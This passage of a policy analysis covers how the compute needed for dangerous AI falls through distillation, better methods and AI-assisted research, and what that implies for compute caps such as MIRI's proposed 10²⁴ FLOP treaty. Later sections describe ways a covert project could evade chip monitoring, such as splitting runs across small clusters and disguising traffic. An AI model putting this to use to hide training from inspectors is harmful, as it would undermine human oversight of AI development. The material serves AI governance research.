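- If V4-Pro gives its probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as the student's training.
- If it writes 800,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each, it does about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is negligible.

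So written solutions are by far the cheaper kind of lesson, but they come on top of ordinary pretraining and do not replace it.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied when distillation beats ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training data and its teacher's loss. If a good teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does as well. If a developer would have to train a teacher for only one student, it is generally better to spend all the compute on the student. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student when the gap between them is too large.

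These results suggest that distillation mostly helps a small model reach its limit sooner and does not raise the limit. However, the experiments measured how well small models predict text after training on a teacher model's probabilities. They didn't cover training on a teacher's written reasoning, which has produced much larger gains on tests.

Leaving out T is right when a suitable teacher is available. V4-Pro's parameters are public, and nobody can withdraw them. A group that wants a smaller model with similar skills needs only enough compute to generate training examples with the teacher and train the student on them. It needs less if someone has already published the teacher's solutions.

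Leaving out the teacher's training compute is wrong when no model has the ability in question. An AI that matches a large organisation of experts can't be distilled until someone has trained one, and the compute used to train a student doesn't show how the first one could be made. A distilled model does prove that a small network can hold the ability, which lowers the upper bound on the compute needed to run such a model. Some unknown method might find the right parameter values without a teacher, but distillation doesn't demonstrate such a method.

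A teacher model may also exist but be hard to learn from. The leading models are available only through their developers' servers, and the developers can hide the reasoning, limit how much text each customer gets and refuse dangerous requests. If a teacher refuses to discuss viruses, a student trained on its answers will learn little about them from it.

#### Distillation and the falling price of use

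*The Price of Progress* estimates that the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has been falling about threefold a year. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the main reason is distillation, in which small models learn from bigger ones. As the biggest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them, which then reach levels of quality that used to require a larger model.

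The R1 models fit this account, but Byrnes proposes it without measurements. The s1 result also suggests that part of the gain comes from learning to reason at length, which a model can do without a teacher, though less efficiently. If Byrnes is right, small models would improve more slowly once developers stopped training larger ones, because the larger models they learn from would no longer get better.

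Distillation may also explain some of the fall in training compute. In Epoch AI's review, Ho calls synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case that better data produced most of the gains. But Ho isn't fully convinced that their effect is large enough, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

### How far consumer hardware lags behind

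In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The top card was then Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months before.

A more recent comparison gives a similar figure. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model that scores about 145 on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level by April 2025, so the smaller model was about ten months behind the frontier. On the same index, the lag for open models of any size has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another measure and puts the best open model about three months behind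 on 3 December. Fitting a model on one card therefore adds perhaps half a year to the lag.

These lags come mostly from public tests. If small models fall further behind on private tests by as much as open models in general do, a ten-month lag would become about a year and a half. That is a guess, but for demanding work, a lag of one to two years seems more realistic than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months.

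Better hardware has not been the main cause of the progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) points out that the largest MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. In that time, the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Whether a model counts as running on consumer hardware also depends on how long the user will wait. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with 25 gigabytes of memory. Reading parameters from disk makes this method slow. V4-Pro's active parameters, for example, take up about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If the computer had to read all of them from a fast disk for every token, at 10 gigabytes a second, a 1,000-token answer would take about 40 minutes. That is too slow for conversation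 but might be good enough for someone with a few important questions.

In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released nine months later, can run on a good gaming PC and has about the same general ability by Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4 scores 143 and Qwen scores slightly higher. Both scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, and the index doesn't test help with weapons. Specialised biology also depends on obscure facts, which small models are worst at storing.

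## Whether cheaper methods can be found without large computers

Training a dangerous model with little compute requires methods that someone must first discover, and discovering them also takes compute. If every large saving in compute took a large computer to find, a limit on chips would also slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

### What research uses compute for

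Researchers test an idea for a better training method by comparing a model trained with the change to one trained without it. They also have to tune the new method, because people have spent years tuning the old one, and a better method can easily perform worse if its settings are badly chosen. Then they repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because many ideas that improve small models don't improve large ones.

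The last step usually costs the most. Suppose a team tests an idea with 20 runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, five of 10²⁰ and one of 10²²:

20 × 10¹⁸ + 5 × 10²⁰ + 10²² ≈ 1.05 × 10²² FLOP

The final check takes 95% of the compute for the whole series. One H100 at 30% of its top speed would need more than a year to run the series, but only about 20 days without the final check. A team that never intends to train a model with more than 10²⁰ FLOP can skip that check.

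Some ideas can't be tested on small models. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that human feedback and training to reason would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of them then. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never solves a problem.

Forethought adds that good ideas are easier to recognise in large experiments. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM about a hundredfold at today's scale, and researchers would find it hard to miss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured only a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so poor settings could hide a much larger share of the gain in a run of that size.

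### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop methods that are now in use. The paper lists 36 innovations in pretraining that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, many of them by way of earlier models in the same families. For each one, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for all the models trained there, and noted the speed of the hardware. Some examples:

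| Innovation | Year | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the same calculation | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 10²³ | not known |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | not known |

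The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 at 30% of top speed could repeat all their experiments in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these nine are ways to divide the same arithmetic among chips, so researchers can check that the answer is still right without training a whole model. However, testing them can take hundreds of chips for a short time.

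Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have stayed within a compute cap. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them. A limit of eight H100s per project would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically.

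The hardware result is the weaker of the two because thirteen of the innovations have no hardware figure, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10²² FLOP. But a team with few chips can run them for longer. Eight H100s at 30% of top speed do about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP in a year, which is more than the experiments behind 28 of the 36 innovations took, though some of those experiments need more chips at once.

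Published papers also leave out most failures. Barnett's totals omit the earlier research that each innovation built on and much of the later work that confirmed it at scale, so the true amounts of compute were higher. But most of these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, and they might have managed with less. The list also covers only pretraining methods that companies have made public.

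The median compute used to develop an innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the same caps would then exclude many more new methods. It's unclear whether compute use is growing because ideas are getting harder to find or just because researchers use the chips they have.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

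Researchers at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. According to Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the largest advances, which account for perhaps 99% of all the efficiency gained, needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate".

This claim is based on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), in which Sanderson, Foley and colleagues call a method compute-dependent if its benefit appears mainly in large runs, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every size. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer improved efficiency 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts 7- to 11-fold, and they class both as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent methods each improved efficiency about 1.7-fold: layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within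 a steady range, and RoPE, which encodes each token's position in the text.

They also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without several of these changes. A gain below 1 means the changed model needed more compute than the plain one.

| Change | Class | Gain, small model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some of the others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
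| Multi-query attention (saves memory during use) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, RoPE and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as the theory predicts, but neither beat the plain model at either size. The three compute-independent methods lost about half of their combined gain when the model slightly more than doubled in size, which doesn't fit that label. The sparse attention results are also puzzling, because the larger model reached a lower loss with it than without it, yet the reported gain is below 1. These experiments are too small and too few to show which methods help at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the argument depends mostly on the estimates from published results.

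XLab's results mostly don't conflict with Barnett's, because Barnett counts every innovation once, however much it saves, while XLab weighs each by its gain. A cap that blocks half of the innovations could prevent most of the progress or very little of it, depending on which half. Sanderson and colleagues also say that their label describes the scale at which a method helps, and that people may well discover the method in small experiments. The Transformer has the largest gain on their list, and on Barnett's it is among the innovations that took the least compute to develop. It was developed on eight P100 GPUs, so unless that counts as a large computer, Josephson is wrong about the most important advance when he states that the largest ones needed large computers to develop.

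Chinchilla's finding did require large experiments, which took 10²³ FLOP. The mistake it corrected made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP, so small experiments would hardly have revealed it. But a group limited to small runs would have lost little by not knowing about it. In general, an improvement that only large experiments can detect probably matters only for large runs. Reasoning is an important exception. Companies developed it on large models, then taught it to small models using little compute, by training them on the large models' written solutions.

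Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a fair description of the companies, but a hundred H100s is not many. At 30% of top speed, a hundred H100s perform almost 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, more than twice the compute used for the most compute-intensive innovation on Barnett's list.

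DeepSeek is the usual example of research under a shortage of chips. US export controls kept it from getting the best chips, yet its V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B after 2.8 million hours of training on slower chips, compared with Llama's 30.8 million chip-hours. However, 2.8 million chip-hours is still 2,000 chips running for two months. DeepSeek's case is good evidence that export controls don't stop a well-funded company from finding better methods, but it is little help in judging what a team with eight chips could do.

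### Research on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a limit on compute stopped companies from adding chips but let them keep the ones they have. How fast methods would then improve depends largely on the returns to software research, usually written r. In the standard model,

S = k × Rʳ

where S is how efficiently software uses compute, R is all the research effort so far and k is a constant. If R doubles, S rises by a factor of 2ʳ. When r is 1, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency.

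The value of r becomes critical if AI does the research itself. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so efficiency feeds back into effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go as follows:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for five doublings |
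|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.4 years |

Above the threshold of one, progress speeds up without any new chips until something else stops it. This is the software intelligence explosion that Davidson and others write about. In the formula the speedup never ends, but in reality progress can't reduce the compute needed below the minimum. Below the threshold, progress keeps slowing but doesn't stop.

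Estimates of r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, fall on both sides of one. Ho notes that they assume efficiency has grown threefold a year. Replacing threefold with Ho's tenfold would multiply r by ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. But they also attribute all the gains to researchers, including any that came from training larger models with existing methods. Such gains would end if the chips stayed the same. After weighing both corrections, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, though still possible.

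The model also leaves out experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes them:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. As a rough estimate from the same formula, a group with a company's researchers but a thousandth of its chips would make progress about 22 times more slowly. If AI running on those same chips did the research, the group would also have a thousandth of the labour, and progress would be a thousand times slower. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and a group that wants only small models needs smaller experiments. The formula also leaves out anything the group could learn from published work.

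### Anthropic's faster year

The best evidence on how much AI already contributes to research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks since October 2025, compared with the period from March 2024 until then. METR thinks AI's help probably explains most of the speed-up today.

Both the speed-up and AI's share are uncertain. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at AI's share.

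Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Growth in training compute produces part of the progress and has not accelerated, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold today because the easier ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

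Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. If that growth in research compute is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli takes this as an argument for regulating the compute used for research.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on AI helping with research, is that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic began later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread still running in November 2026, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models then, and AI agents were not yet good enough to do much research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

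The public data can't settle whether progress sped up because of AI's help or because of a switch to reinforcement learning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. But nostalgebraist accepts that the pace has changed and disputes only the cause. The next year or two should be more informative. If AI's help is the cause, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve, whereas a switch to reinforcement learning should raise the pace once and keep it there.

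Even on METR's reading, AI has so far sped up research at a company with many chips for experiments. A small group could get some of the same help by running an open model on a few chips. It would then have plenty of ideas and code, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

### A brain in a box

All of this assumes that better methods will resemble current ones, but Byrnes expects them to be different. In his "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, a small team discovers a method that learns like the human brain, unlike today's language models, and needs little compute to train or run. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research might separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, so governments and other developers would have little warning.

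Discovering such a method could also take little compute. A method that learned like a child should show striking results long before it finished twenty years of simulated learning. Two years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A hundred gaming cards could do that in nine days, so a team using them could try dozens of designs a year.

In response to proposals for large gains without more training compute, Ho asks "why haven't we found these innovations already?" The question is especially relevant here because thousands of university groups and companies have had enough hardware for such experiments for years, and several have tried to build systems that learn new skills as quickly as people do. Byrnes answers that the obstacle is understanding the brain's method. More hardware won't help with that, and few AI researchers are working on it.

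Neither side has much direct evidence. The brain makes it plausible that such a method exists, but doesn't show how many designs would fail before one worked. If researchers had to find it by blind trial, the total compute could be closer to the 10³³ FLOP of Cotra's genome anchor than to a few weeks on gaming cards. Each discovery about the brain could remove a large part of that search, and laboratory work on brains uses hardly any FLOP. The Transformer is the nearest precedent for a major discovery on a small machine. Its inventors built on years of other people's research on neural networks, and a team working in a basement would have much more research to build on.

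## What the estimates imply for a limit on computing power

A government that tries to limit AI by controlling chips needs to know how many chips a dangerous project would use. The table below uses two estimates based on the human example: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run a system that matches one person, and 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, if a computer could learn as efficiently as a person does. The last row describes a hypothetical laboratory that runs ten thousand copies at ten times human speed and uses an equal amount of compute for experiments. All chips run at 30% of top speed.

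| | Running compute (FLOP/s) | H100s to run it | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s to train it in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human-equivalent | 10¹⁵ | 3 | 10²⁴ | 430 |
| Ten thousand copies | 10¹⁹ | 33,000 | 10²⁴ | 430 |
| Automated research laboratory | 2 × 10²⁰ | 670,000 | 10²⁴ | 430 |

The training figures are the same in every row because copying a finished model takes almost no compute. A limit on training therefore determines whether such a model exists, but only a limit on chips determines how many copies can work at once. If the laboratory needed ten kinds of specialist and had to train each one separately, training would take 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

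The estimates of how many chips are needed to run the AI could be far off. Carlsmith's main range extends a hundredfold in either direction, so ten thousand copies might need as few as 330 chips or as many as 3.3 million. A single copy might also need about 1,000 chips for memory alone, though many copies could share those chips.

On the central figures, the laboratory would use almost half of the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Few organisations could afford that. But if a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro became good enough, ten thousand copies writing 20 tokens a second each would need only about 70 H100s in theory and several times that in practice.

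### How soon the requirement could fall below a limit

Suppose the first dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Leading companies already exceed that amount. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten such models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If the compute needed for the same capability then falls by a constant factor every year,

years = log(10²⁶ ÷ target) ÷ log(yearly factor)

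The slowest and fastest rates below are the ends of the range that Barnett quotes, and the middle one is Ho's best guess.

| Yearly fall | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to 10²² FLOP | Years to 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

A higher starting point adds little time. If the first dangerous model took 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough guess for GPT-6 Astra, every figure would rise by 3.1 years in the top row, 1.5 in the middle row and 0.8 in the bottom row.

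Now suppose that no method can ever beat the lifetime estimate, so that the requirement approaches a floor of 10²⁴ FLOP without reaching it.

| Yearly fall | Years to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to 10²² or 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 | never |
| 10-fold | 2 | 3 | never |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 | never |

The requirement falls to twice the floor about as quickly as it would have fallen to 10²⁴ FLOP with no floor. After that, a ban on runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more would keep working forever, but with almost no margin.

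The height of the floor matters more here than the yearly rate. If the floor were at 10²³ FLOP instead, a run of 10²⁴ would be enough after 4.3 years at the slowest rate and 14 months at the fastest, hardly later than with no floor. The lifetime estimate is an upper bound on what an expert needs, so there is no particular reason to expect the true floor to match it exactly.

### Chips, money and one gaming card

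Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Renting one for a year cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At 30% of top speed, the same four amounts of compute come to:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for three months | Price of the chips | Rent | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 43,000 | $1.1 billion | $220 million | 130,000 years |
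| 10²⁴ | 430 | $11 million | $2.2 million | 1,300 years |
| 10²² | 5 | $130,000 | $22,000 | 13 years |
| 10²¹ | 1 | $26,000 | $2,200 | 16 months |

The last column uses Byrnes's figure of 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for that gaming card and ignores the card's memory, which is too small for large models to be practical. A covert project needs a few hundred chips and a few million dollars to carry out 10²⁴ FLOP, while a patient hobbyist could carry out 10²¹ FLOP.

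Chips also deliver more performance per dollar over time. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%). Epoch AI found that it was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a longer-run figure of about 30% a year. The top speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has risen faster, by 68.7% a year according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), but newer chips also cost more. Rents can rise for a while, as the H100's did by almost 40% in the five months to March 2026, because demand outran supply.

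If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, a tenfold fall in the compute needed over one year becomes a fifteenfold fall in the money needed. Cheaper chips would matter even if the compute needed could not fall below some floor. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP that costs $2.2 million in rented chips today would cost $100,000 after about eight years at that rate, or twelve at 30% a year. A single gaming card would have to be 1,300 times as fast as an RTX 4090 to finish the run within a year. That would take 18 years at 49% a year and 27 at 30%, if gaming cards kept pace with data-centre chips and neither trend slowed. A floor could therefore keep the legal limit valid for decades, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller machines.

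### A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It sorts training runs by size:

- States ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must hand over their code and data for review. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
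- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.
- Further training of models that predate the treaty may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s has to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 8-bit arithmetic and good software, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. A group that stayed within the cluster limit could therefore do an illegal run of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, but would need two years to reach the ban line of 10²⁴ FLOP.

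MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers and says that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence, or an automated AI researcher, would take. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. They can calculate the training FLOP beforehand, and inspectors can check it. Scaling laws are little help in choosing a threshold, partly because they assume that methods and data stay the same.

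MIRI therefore started from models that seemed safe. In August 2025 DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was near the state of the art, and MIRI did not consider even the leading models dangerous in the relevant sense. A limit slightly below DeepSeek-V3's training compute left some margin for methods to improve during the year or two before a treaty could take effect. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

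MIRI calls the result a "gamble", and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty starts. The second is that 10²² FLOP will remain too little even if some people break the treaty's ban on research into better methods.

Other proposals and laws set different thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes a serious risk above 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶, as a reader of MIRI's post points out, but both impose duties on developers without banning anything. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans to reserve training runs above a certain size for a joint international laboratory, with the threshold at 10²³ FLOP in one plan and 10²⁴ in another. These thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand, as one would expect if they were guesses.

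MIRI's ban line equals the central estimate for a human lifetime of learning. This appears to be a coincidence, since MIRI bases its explanation on the models of 2025 and doesn't mention human learning. But it means that a training run at the ban line could be enough to produce an AI with a human expert's abilities. MIRI's monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, the low end of the lifetime range. Such an AI would be far less capable than a superintelligence, which is what the treaty aims to prevent, but thousands of copies of one that was expert in AI research could look for the better methods that the treaty is meant to suppress.

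The margin that MIRI left for progress has also shrunk. At Ho's rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what took about 10²⁵ when the proposal came out in November 2025. OpenAI has also since rated a model "Critical" for cyberattacks. A treaty signed today on the same reasoning would probably need a lower limit. The proposal lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

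### Barnett's closing window

Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, describes what happens if methods keep improving. First, a training run below the ban line becomes enough to produce a dangerous model, and governments must lower the line. Then an unmonitored cluster becomes enough, so they must monitor smaller clusters as well. Eventually a single consumer chip is enough, and monitoring probably becomes infeasible.

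Scher and colleagues reason that, for the same level of assurance, the largest unmonitored cluster must shrink as fast as the compute needed. At threefold a year, the allowance of 16 H100s falls to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. It reaches the power of a single RTX 4090 after

- 4.8 years at threefold a year;
- 2.3 years at tenfold;
- 1.3 years at 60-fold.

Sixteen chips are already hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. After 13 to 20 years of hardware progress at the rates above, a single gaming card would match the computing power of 16 H100s and would itself count as a cluster that needs monitoring.

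A group could also split a large run among many small clusters connected by the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine this way, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic.

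The absolute number of hidden chips matters, not their share of the total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. A thousand H100s would be only one in 100,000 of that total, but they could do 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks.

Barnett considers better methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published idea, whereas governments can repair a failure to monitor chips or switch the chips off. He concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well. "A few months" is right only if methods improve at the fastest estimated rates or the first dangerous model needs little more compute than the limit allows. If such a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, a limit of 10²⁴ works for 13 months even if methods improve 60-fold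 a year, and for four years if they improve threefold. Barnett's more important point is that nobody will know when the limit stops working, since no test shows in advance how much compute a dangerous model needs.

This argument depends on how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, and on that rate continuing in training runs small enough to hide. Both are disputed. Researchers measured the rate while companies were free to buy chips, run experiments and publish, and a serious treaty would change all three.

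### Whether a limit could last

Some people expect a limit on chips to hold for decades because they think most progress depends on large computers. One of them, from the organisation Lightcone, commented on *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The commenter had worked on the scenario but favours a variant that heavily restricts the supply of chips, and thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another reader of the scenario estimates that about 90% of progress depends on scale or compute.

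If a model now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would block it for 15 years only if training efficiency grew by no more than 36% a year, and for 30 years only if it grew by no more than 17%. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, that is seven to fifteen times slower than Ho's estimate of tenfold growth a year. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, slowing progress this much with the same number of researchers would require a 90- to 400-fold cut in the chips used for research. A strict treaty might achieve a cut this drastic.

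If efficiency improved at the lowest published rates, such a long delay would be easy to achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) discusses a breakdown of pretraining progress from 2012 to 2023, when efficiency rose by a factor of 6,930. Changes whose benefit grows with scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for the rest, or 9% a year. At that rate, reducing the compute needed from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take about half a century.

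That figure is too low to use for planning, and the paper notes that other measures are much higher. The breakdown covers changes to pretraining methods, whereas the small-run experiments that also varied the data found gains of 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in ten years. It would fall that far much sooner at Ho's rate, so this camp and Barnett's disagree most about the size of the gains in small runs.

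A limit would also last longer if fewer chips meant slower research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the rate at which efficiency A improves as depending on experimental compute E and on how hard new ideas are to find, which is captured by the term A^(1−β). With E fixed, the yearly percentage gain is proportional to A^(−β). If β were 0.5, an illustrative value, the yearly percentage gain would fall to a tenth of its original level once efficiency had risen a hundredfold. But the model treats experiments as the only input and leaves out human and AI researchers, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

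The remaining danger for a long-lasting limit is a sudden discovery. A participant in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, another discussion of the scenario, argues that radically new designs that need far less compute than leading models have been rare. That is true, but a limit meant to last thirty years must still work if one appears.

#### A limit as a delay

Others think a limit can only delay superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal that postpones it from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, told the *80,000 Hours* podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the aim is roughly a decade of slower, more open development, partly to work out how to give AI the right goals. MIRI hopes for a longer delay, potentially decades, but also intends its treaty to end once people can build superintelligence safely.

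This view rests on a low estimate of the minimum compute. If a dangerous model could eventually run and learn on a few gaming cards, as Byrnes thinks, every enforceable limit is above the minimum, and the only open question is when someone will find the method. One critic of *AI 2040* concludes that governments should restrict the publication of research, as they do with nuclear weapons research. The scenario's supporters reply that it already slows research considerably, and Kokotajlo worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

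What happens when a limit ends depends on how it bought time. The deal in *AI 2040* pauses software progress but lets countries keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, the explosion would be about 25 (5²) times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 (5⁴) times as fast if it broke down in 2040. A process that would have taken a year could then take a day. The fivefold figure is the AI Futures Project's own estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, an explosion in 2040 would be 16 times as fast. MIRI's treaty avoids much of this problem because it lets the two leading countries cap the production of new chips.

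A reader of MIRI's post thinks that 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day, might be enough for a superintelligence. Nobody could police every such chip, so the reader advises choosing a plan that doesn't require enforcing so low a limit. Because the minimum is unknown, following this advice means deciding early what the delay is for and not counting on the limit to last longer than the delay.
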